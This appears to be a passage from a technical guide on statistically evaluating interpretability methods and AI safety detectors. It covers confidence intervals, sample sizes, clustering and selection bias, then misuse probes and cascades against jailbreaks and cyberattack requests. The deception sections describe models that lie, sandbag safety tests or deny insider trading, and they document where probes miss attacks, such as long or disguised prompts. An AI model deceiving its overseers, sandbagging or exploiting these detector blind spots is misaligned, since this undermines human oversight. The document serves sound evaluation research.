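A gain is worthwhile if the whole interval lies above 2 points. It is real but may be too small if the interval lies above zero and includes 2. The result is negative if the whole interval lies below 2, and inconclusive if the interval includes both zero and 2. The estimated gain of 1.6 points appears twice in the table, and in those two cases whether the bank learns that the list helps depends only on the amount of data.

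A result can be negative even when the gain is above zero. If the 400 disagreements split 225 to 175, the gain would be 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The list would improve the judge, but not enough to justify using it.

Lakens warns that a badly run experiment can also fail to show an effect. For example, if a bug cuts off the end of the judge's prompt, where the list is, the judge's accuracy won't improve even if the list is very useful. To check for this, the engineer can put a hint that should obviously help, such as the correct answer, in the list's place and see whether accuracy rises.

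*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives an example of the inconclusive case. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English. Denamganaï tested whether these descriptions favour a true account of an activation over a fluent one with a single false claim. The true account won 60.2% of the time, against 50% by chance, with a standard error of 6.7 points from 35 cases. Denamganaï describes this as barely above chance. But the 90% interval runs from about 49% to 71%, so the method could be no better than guessing, or it could be good enough to help an auditor.

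### How much data the bank needs

The bank can estimate in advance how many conversations it needs for a negative result:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² · v / δ².

The number 1.645 corresponds to the 90% interval, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of success. The variance v of the scores is roughly the share of conversations on which the two versions disagree, here 8%. The symbol δ is the distance between the true gain and the smallest worthwhile gain. If the list has no effect, δ is 2 points and the bank needs about 1,240 conversations. If the true gain is 1 point, δ is 1 point and the bank needs four times as many.

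Miller uses a similar formula to plan a test that should detect a difference of 3 points. The answer is 969 questions, and Miller recommends at least 1,000 for new evaluations. (The correlation that Miller assumes between the two models actually implies a smaller variance, for which 727 questions would be enough.)

The bank can measure the disagreement rate in a pilot on validation data, which is set aside for making choices. Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between agreement rates on the validation and test data for models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark. For analyses without a simple formula, they recommend simulation, in which the researcher assumes a true gain, generates thousands of artificial test sets, runs the planned analysis on each and counts how often it detects the gain.

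A small test also exaggerates the gains it detects. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A study with 25 people has only about a 30% chance of finding a significant preference. To reach significance, at least 18 of the 25 must choose B, so any study that succeeds reports a preference of at least 72%. Real benchmarks can also be too small to detect typical gains. SST-2, a set of film review sentences, has 1,821 test items, and Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.02 points to have an 80% chance of showing a significant improvement. Papers that claimed a new record on SST-2 reported an average improvement of 0.57 points.

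Asking the judge about each conversation several times averages out randomness in its answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of conversations in the bank. In an example where questions vary widely in difficulty, Miller calculates that collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of a model's score, and that no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

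### What counts as one observation

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent. If 50 fraudsters used the same script, the judge will probably get most of their conversations right or most of them wrong, so the 50 conversations contain much less information than 50 unrelated ones.

Miller uses DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, to show how large this effect can be. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 when the calculation treated all questions as independent, and 1.34 when it treated each passage as a cluster. The questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. If the bank's conversations were as strongly clustered, the interval for the gain of 0.4 points would widen to between −1.6 and 2.4, and the negative result would become inconclusive.

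To allow for clusters, the bank can subtract the average gain from each score, add up the results within each script, and calculate the standard error from these totals. It can also use a bootstrap, which draws whole scripts at random with replacement until it has as many as the original data, recalculates the gain, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of these recalculated gains is the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for measures without a convenient formula. With only a few scripts, both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow.

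The right unit also depends on the claim. For a claim about this bank's fraud detector, the unit may be a script or a customer. For the claim that SAE latents improve classifiers in general, the unit is the dataset, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks. An SAE that beats its baseline on one task with 100,000 examples has succeeded on only one task. For the claim that a tool reveals hidden behaviours, the unit is the behaviour or the trained model, and repeated audits of the same model, as in AuditBench, do not increase the number of units.

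Zhong and colleagues follow this rule in Pando. RelP's accuracy of 79.7% on models without explanations comes from 21,600 predictions, 90 for each of 240 models. Treating the predictions as independent would give a 90% interval of about half a point either way, but they used the 240 model averages and got 2.1 points. Part of that spread comes from deliberately mixing easy and hard rules. Calculating the interval within each difficulty level would give about 1.4 points, still three times the figure that assumes independent predictions.

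They did not report intervals for the paired differences, though every method was given the same examples from the same models. Combining the separate intervals as if they came from different models puts RelP's lead over the ten examples alone between about 1.6 and 7.8 points. A paired interval would probably be narrower, because the same rules are hard for all methods.

Perfect scores need the same care. The descriptions in Denamganaï's study identified the right activation in all 320 comparisons, but these came from 40 conversations with eight comparisons each. If the 320 comparisons were independent, one could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but with conversations as the unit, one can say only that failures occur in fewer than about 7% of them.

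Training adds another source of variation. A fine-tuned model or an SAE depends on its seed, the number that determines its random starting weights and usually the order of its training examples. If the bank trains each method only once, it cannot tell a better method from a lucky run. It should train both with several seeds, average the results for each conversation, and report how much the gain varies between seeds. With five seeds and 5,000 conversations, the sample size is still 5,000, not 25,000.

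If a method selects parts of a model, the bootstrap should repeat the selection on each resample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this for circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They resampled each dataset 100 times, searched for a new circuit each time, and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. When they generated new datasets instead of resampling, the overlap rose to 0.790, so the bootstrap may exaggerate how much a circuit would change with fresh data.

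### The bias from picking the best of many variants

Suppose the engineer tries latents from each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, and none of them helps the judge. On 500 conversations, each measured gain has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best-scoring layer would appear to gain 2.5 points on average, more than the smallest worthwhile gain. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so the real figure would be lower, but the best layer's measured gain would still be biased upward. Choosing latents, thresholds or prompts by their test results inflates the measured gain in the same way, and an ordinary confidence interval around the best score does not account for this.

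The remedy is to split the data into three parts. The engineer trains on the first part, chooses among variants using the second (the validation data), and runs only the chosen variant on the third (the test data). All conversations that follow the same script belong in the same part. The engineer should also decide beforehand how many variants to try, and try the same number for the baseline. If the engineer tries 26 layers for the list, the judge alone should get 26 versions of its prompt.

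Claude Code tested its 78 versions of an interpretability agent only on car-buying models without explanations. The final version beat RelP by 2.0 points on those models. Zhong and colleagues then tested it on other models, and its lead was 1.4 points on the film and policy models and 0.8 on models with misleading explanations. Selecting a version on the car-buying models would produce this kind of decline, but each score has an interval of two to four points either way, so chance could also explain it.

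Searching for important neurons involves far more comparisons. If a researcher tests 10,000 neurons that have no effect, each at the 5% level, about 500 will appear to have one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) says that statisticians could contribute to interpretability with tests that account for such screening. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This makes real effects hard to find, so it may be better to test a short list of promising neurons on new data.

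The analysis can vary too. Méloux and colleagues looked for the circuit that a small Llama model uses to name a year later than a given one. They varied how they combined scores across inputs and what they replaced activations with. One version produced a circuit with 10 connections and another a circuit with 28, with only 3 in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so a researcher who had tried both could not have chosen between them on accuracy and could have published whichever made the better story.

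### Writing the plan down

Preregistration means recording these decisions, with a date, before looking at the test results. A public registry works well, but a company can also give the document to someone outside the team. Lakens notes that clinical trials are expected to state their equivalence limits in advance and recommends the same for psychology.

The bank's plan should name the two versions of the judge, the measure and the smallest worthwhile gain, with the cost calculation behind it. It should describe how the bank will split the data, how many variants and seeds each method gets, and which unit the interval uses. It should also cover foreseeable problems, such as conversations the judge refuses to classify. The bank can still change the plan if something goes wrong, as long as it reports what it changed and whether it had already seen any results.

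The bank also has to decide in advance when to stop collecting data. If it tests 500 conversations and collects more only when the result is disappointing, there is a second opportunity for a gain to appear by chance. If the bank wants the option of collecting more, it can plan for two analyses, one after 500 conversations and one after 5,000, and use 95% intervals for both. The risk of wrongly declaring a gain is then at most 5% across the two analyses.

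None of this needs to restrict exploration. A researcher browsing latents for an unexpected concept has no hypothesis to preregister yet, and Tomek and colleagues say that strict decision rules may be unnecessary for such work. If the researcher finds something promising, they can write a plan then and test the idea on data that wasn't used to find it.

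## Measuring added detection value

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when the cases it should detect are rare. If 100 of a chatbot's one million conversations are harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harmful conversations are, and researchers can calculate it without choosing a threshold. But a company using the detector has to choose one, and a detector with a good AUROC can still work poorly at every threshold where the company can afford to review the flagged conversations.

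### Why AUROC is not enough

Suppose a detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of the conversations it flags are harmful. At a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 80 harmful conversations and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 7% of the conversations it flags are harmful.

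If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged conversation, the looser threshold requires about 840 hours of review and the stricter one about 90. Finding each of the 15 additional harmful conversations therefore takes about 50 extra hours. That may be worth it if users are asking how to make nerve gas, but not if they are trying to trick the chatbot into giving them a discount.

Detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at such thresholds. Suppose detector A scores 90 of the 100 harmful conversations above every harmless one and scores the other 10 at random. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detector B scores every harmful conversation above 95% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 5%, so its AUROC is also 0.95. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 90 harmful conversations and B catches none. B starts to catch them only when the company accepts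 about 50,000 false alarms.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 could still miss every harmful conversation at a false positive rate just below 0.1%. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful conversations caught against the false positive rate, and rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the curve's width.

The most useful single number is the share of harmful cases caught at a low false positive rate fixed beforehand. The company should choose the threshold on one set of harmless conversations and measure the false positive rate again on another, ideally real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic tuned two misuse detectors to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the detectors led to refusals in 0.073% and 0.038% of cases.

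Measuring such low rates takes many harmless conversations. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 1,000 of them will produce no false alarms about 37% of the time. If a test of that size produces none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms in the million. With 100,000 harmless conversations, the company can expect about 100 false alarms, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.08% and 0.12%.

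Harmful conversations are harder to collect, but the test set can contain a much larger proportion of them than real traffic does, because the share caught depends only on the harmful cases and the false positive rate only on the harmless ones. The company can use these two rates and its own estimate of how common harm is to estimate what proportion of flagged conversations will be harmful in practice.

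### Calibration, unfamiliar data and cost

A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the conversations to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are harmful. Detectors trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples are usually badly calibrated for real traffic. With such training, a score of 0.99 means that the evidence favours harm by 99 to 1. But harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1 in the company's traffic, so the odds of harm are only

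99 × (1 / 9,999) ≈ 0.0099,

or a probability of about 1%. Correcting all scores in this way leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. It matters when somebody reads a score as a probability, for instance to decide whether a review is worth its cost. To check calibration, researchers can group conversations with similar scores and compare the average predicted probability with the share that is actually harmful.

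A detector also has to work on data unlike its training data, and an average over all test sets can hide where it fails. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes without very long prompts, then tested them on attack requests surrounded by huge amounts of ordinary code. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attack requests as stories. The table gives error rates in percent for three probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and three prompted LLM judges.

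| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 41.8 |
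| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 |

The three probes look similar on short attacks. On long ones, the linear probe misses almost everything because it averages its scores over all tokens. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 100-token request contributes about 0.01% of the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but the rest of a long prompt still dilutes the signal. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids the dilution, but any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long prompt could score highly by accident. One such probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The rolling probe compromises by averaging scores over ten-token windows and using the highest average.

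Some of the test sets were small. The false positive rates on harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably contained only 61 conversations, too few to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate.

The cost per case should include human work as well as computing. If a judge costs a tenth of a cent per conversation, running it on a million conversations costs $1,000. Reviewing the 1,080 conversations flagged at the stricter threshold costs $3,600 at $40 an hour. A detector that costs nothing to run but raises twice as many false alarms would cost more overall.

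### Two tests of added value

Even a detector that does well on all of these measures may add nothing to the detectors a company already has. Kantamneni and colleagues test for this with an ensemble test they call the "quiver of arrows". They train several baseline detectors, choose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data and record its AUROC on test data. They then add the new method to the candidates and repeat the choice:

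gain = test AUROC of the best of (baselines + new method) − test AUROC of the best baseline,

where "best" always means best on validation data. If the validation data favour one of the baselines both times, the gain is zero. It is negative if the new method wins on validation data but does worse on the test. The same procedure works with the share caught at a fixed false positive rate.

This test simulates choosing a single detector. It can miss the value of a method that is slightly worse overall but catches different cases, because that method may never be chosen, even if combining it with a baseline would work best.

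The black-to-white boost is a monitor's performance with a white-box signal, such as a probe's scores, minus its performance without that signal. Parrack and colleagues proposed it in 2025 for deception probes, where the labels are also often uncertain. The bank's test of its judge with and without a list of latents makes the same kind of comparison.

Suppose a test set contains 500 harmful conversations, and the judge's threshold is set to give a false positive rate of 0.1% both with and without the probe's scores. The judge catches 350 of the conversations without the scores and 380 with them, a boost of 6 percentage points. If adding the scores results in 50 new catches and 20 new misses, the 90% interval for the boost is about 3.3 to 8.7 points.

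Researchers should also report how well the probe does alone. If it catches 385 of these conversations by itself, adding it to the judge does improve detection, but the company would do better to drop the judge. Another useful comparison is the judge plus a second text-based detector, because combining almost any two good detectors helps a little. The probe's access to the model's internals matters only if adding the probe helps more than adding that second detector.

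### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ensemble test on tasks such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes worked best. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on these activations: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They chose among ten settings for each kind.

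To build the SAE probes, the researchers compared each latent's average activation on positive and negative training examples. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and fitted a linear probe to them.

With up to 1,024 clean training examples per task, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. This was unsurprising, since an ordinary probe can find a good direction by itself with enough data. If latents correspond to real concepts, they should help most when data are poor, so the researchers tried four harder conditions.

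| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Ensemble test | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Ensemble test | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of training labels flipped | SAE probe against linear probe | No advantage for SAEs |
| Changed data | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | SAE probe against linear probe | SAE probes often worse |

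The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer reliably predicted test performance. The main results for the other conditions also held on Llama-3.1-8B. Performance rose slightly across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The ensemble test may have been somewhat unfair to SAEs when data were scarce. With a handful of examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. A practitioner with no evidence that an SAE probe was better would probably have kept the ordinary probe. But SAE probes also did worse on average in a direct comparison with logistic regression, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't explain the overall result.

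A latent that responds to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC above 0.99 for detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. When GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The AUROC fell because the latent did not represent the concept in general, although its label was accurate for English.

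Several apparent successes disappeared when the researchers improved the baselines. Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest value in a text. Its baseline did the same with each number in an activation. That baseline is weak because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning by itself, while a latent is supposed to have one. A stronger baseline, an attention probe, removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins.

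SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in data. In a set of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent that responded to punctuation separated them with an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later ran an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Results were more mixed on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. An SAE latent flagged sentences like "He will can go" that CoLA lists as grammatical, and an ordinary probe flagged similar errors. About 25% of the labels the researchers checked were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. The latent did considerably better than the probe on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse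 on the correctly labelled ones.

### SAE probes on unseen jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help a detector recognize harmful intent in jailbreaks it was not trained on. They expected SAEs to help because an ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have to rely on the concept itself.

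The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless, everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Some of the harmful requests contained one of four jailbreaks, including role-play prompts and a string of odd characters found by an optimization program. Other harmless requests looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used two other jailbreaks and two other ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

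A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on an out-of-distribution set of unseen jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could separate the training examples well. Probes with about 20 latents could, and also did well on new examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

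Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of activations instead of the original activations. AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set. There, the probe trained on reconstructions ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, while the probe trained on the original activations almost never did. After the SAE was trained further on chat data, the drop was still 0.039.

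The researchers offer four explanations for the weak performance of the SAE probes:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE's latents may represent the basic concepts only imprecisely.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the SAE's dictionary altogether.
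- The latents may represent accidental patterns in the training data just as well as the concepts that matter, so a probe has no reason to prefer the right ones.

The researchers suspect a mixture of these explanations. If latents are missing or imprecise, better SAEs could help, and the losses in the reconstructed activations suggest that this is at least part of the problem. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, training better SAEs would not solve it. Removing latents that respond to accidental patterns might also help, but the researchers had already cleaned up the formatting differences that the SAEs revealed, and that cleanup helped the linear probe too.

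### Probes compared with text classifiers

Neither study included a detector that read only the text. Google DeepMind and Anthropic compared probes with such detectors when they built misuse detectors for their own chatbots.

Kramár and colleagues combined all error rates into one weighted figure. A rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate on ordinary prompts counted as much as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of attacks missed. In the company's million conversations, one missed attack would therefore count as much as 1,000 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error, at 2.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.2%. The rolling probe had 2.6% and Flash Lite 3.7%.

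The paper claims at one point that a variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but its own table gives that probe an error of 2.5%, which is higher than the errors for Flash and Pro. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The probes also had more chances to do well, because the researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one that performed best on validation data, while they tried nine prompts for the judges. So it is hard to argue from these results that the probe detects attacks better than a good judge.

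Running the probe takes less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a separate language model, according to Kramár and colleagues, because the probe reuses the chatbot's activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in the training data for an attention probe, its error fell to 2.4%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

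Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether a probe adds anything to a text classifier, so their study is a good example of a black-to-white boost. They wanted to detect conversations in which Claude gives dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their text classifiers were two fine-tuned language models that read the user's request together with the answer. One was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was about a third of its size.

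The probe read activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Training it was hard because the labels applied to whole conversations, while the probe had to give a score after every token so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through. Harmful conversations often start innocently, and an ordinary training method would teach the probe to score those innocent beginnings as harmful. The researchers averaged the scores z over 16 tokens and weighted the training error at each position t in proportion to exp(z_t). This weighting reduced the influence of positions with low scores and heavily penalized confident false alarms in harmless conversations.

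The test used about 7,000 attempts to extract weapons information, made by people whose attempts had not appeared in the training data. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attempts, fewer than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the larger one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

The researchers then combined pairs of detectors by averaging their scores. Adding the probe to the larger text classifier substantially reduced successful attacks, while adding the smaller text classifier helped only modestly. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, so the probe seems to have detected different things.

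This is good but qualified evidence that the probe adds detection value. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the test data, which inflates the results, although equal weights worked almost as well when averaging the probe with the larger classifier. The comparison also favours the probe because the probe was a better detector than the smaller text classifier. A fairer comparison would use a second text classifier as accurate as the probe.

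The result also doesn't prove that activations contain information that the text lacks. Claude Sonnet 4 is a larger model than Haiku 4.5, so the probe may have done better only because Sonnet represents the same text better. A text classifier based on Sonnet 4 might do as well, and the researchers trained the probe on the scores of such a classifier. But running that classifier on every conversation would take a lot of compute, while the probe adds almost none because it uses activations Sonnet has already produced.

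### Combining probes and text classifiers in stages

Probes take little compute and text classifiers are often more accurate, so both companies use them in a cascade. The probe runs on every conversation and passes doubtful or suspicious ones to a language model. A false alarm from the probe only leads to one run of the language model, so a higher false positive rate, such as 5%, may be acceptable. Detector B from the earlier example is useless by itself but would make an excellent first stage, because at a false positive rate of about 5% it can pass on all 100 harmful conversations. Detector A would miss about 10 of them at the same rate.

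In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe classifies prompts that score below a lower threshold as harmless and those that score above an upper threshold as attacks, and Gemini classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. One version of the cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty intervals mostly overlap, so the evidence for the savings is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

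Anthropic's final system runs a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, sends the conversations it flags to a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and averages the two scores for those conversations. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

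The system used about 40 times less compute than running an older text classifier on everything, but part of that saving came from newer, more efficient models. The probe's contribution is better measured against a cascade that used a small text classifier for screening, where the saving was eightfold. The small classifier used about 77% of that cascade's compute and passed on 10% of the traffic. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute leaves 23% of the total, and passing on 5.5% of the traffic instead of 10% reduces this to about 13%, or an eighth. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new safeguards add about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

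The evidence that the probe made the system harder to break is much weaker. People paid to attack the system with the probe made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. For the earlier cascade without a probe, they found five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time.

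## Detecting lies when the labels are uncertain

Test data for lie detectors is harder to label than test data for misuse detectors. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful regardless of what the chatbot believes, so researchers can label it from the text. But if a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a transfer is free when it costs $5, the text doesn't show whether the chatbot is lying or has the fee wrong. To label the answer a lie, a researcher has to infer what the chatbot believes, and a reliable way to do that would itself be a kind of lie detector.

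Wrong labels also lower some detectors' scores more than others. Suppose a test set contains 100 true answers labelled as honest and 100 false answers labelled as lies, but 20 of the false answers are honest mistakes. A perfect lie detector flags only the other 80. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of answers labelled as lies that it flags and the share labelled as honest that it passes, is 0.90. A program that only checks facts flags all 100 false answers and scores 1.00, although it uses no information about what the model believes.

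### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably just learned a response to the name. One way to test whether a behaviour is a reflex is to change the situation. A dog that whines at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden will probably keep whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical.

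Role-play also makes it uncertain whether a response should be labeled a lie. A prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, and when they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the character.

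A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. They think Gemini's belief about its identity had changed, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

One remedy is to read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and label an answer deceptive if the reasoning states a plan to deceive. For current models this usually gives clear labels. But it labels deceptive answers as honest when the reasoning doesn't state the plan, and a detector that only reacts to talk about deceiving people would score very well against these labels.

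### Labels based on belief

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in November 2025, counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, regardless of the model's intentions. To establish what the model believes, researchers ask it the same question several times without any pressure to lie. If its answers agree, a later answer that contradicts them counts as a lie.

This is easier to check than intent, but it covers statements most people would not call lies. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives an example from the benchmark. The model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, then that it will now give a deceptive answer for the sake of the exercise, and finally that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

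The model may also lack a firm belief about the answer. One part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. It labels an answer a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless phrasings but wrongly when the question stresses the potential for harm. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had another language model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. A wrong key does not necessarily make a label wrong, since the label depends on the tested model's own belief. But the higher figure for lies would make sense if the tested model had sometimes been guessing and then guessed again. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects published results.

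### A deception probe and its threshold

The best-known probe for deception comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. To train one version, they gave a model simple factual statements with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They cut each statement short, for example after "The blue whale is the", so that the probe could not detect whether the statement was true. They trained the probe to identify, from the model's activations, which instruction the model had received.

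Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The best probe had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

In the insider trading test, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip, trades on it, and then denies having inside information when its manager asks. The tip, the trade and the denial are all in the conversation, so an LLM judge that compares them might detect the deception as well as an interpretability method does.

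The threshold was also set incorrectly. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set it from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the chat responses. The method as described averages the token scores within each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of responses exceed it. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

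We learn little from even a correct threshold of this kind about false alarms on honest answers in situations that tempt a model to lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

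### Matching the probe to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices matter. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%.

They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair of instructions, chosen on separate validation data, gave 0.721. Using the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is too high because they chose those probes using the test results. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so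 some of the advantage is real.

A company won't usually know which probe will do best on future lies, but it may know which type of lie it is worried about. To simulate this, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each type. The matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance. It beat the original probe for 12 types. These results only compare probes with each other, so they don't show whether a text judge would have done better than all of them.

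### Models that researchers trained to lie

A model that lies because its prompt tells it to may differ from one that learned to lie in training. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models they train to show a known behaviour. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. For three of the families, the developers had checked only the behaviour. The evidence was among the best for Gender Secret, a model trained to treat its user as female while denying that it knows the user's gender, but on new questions it still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

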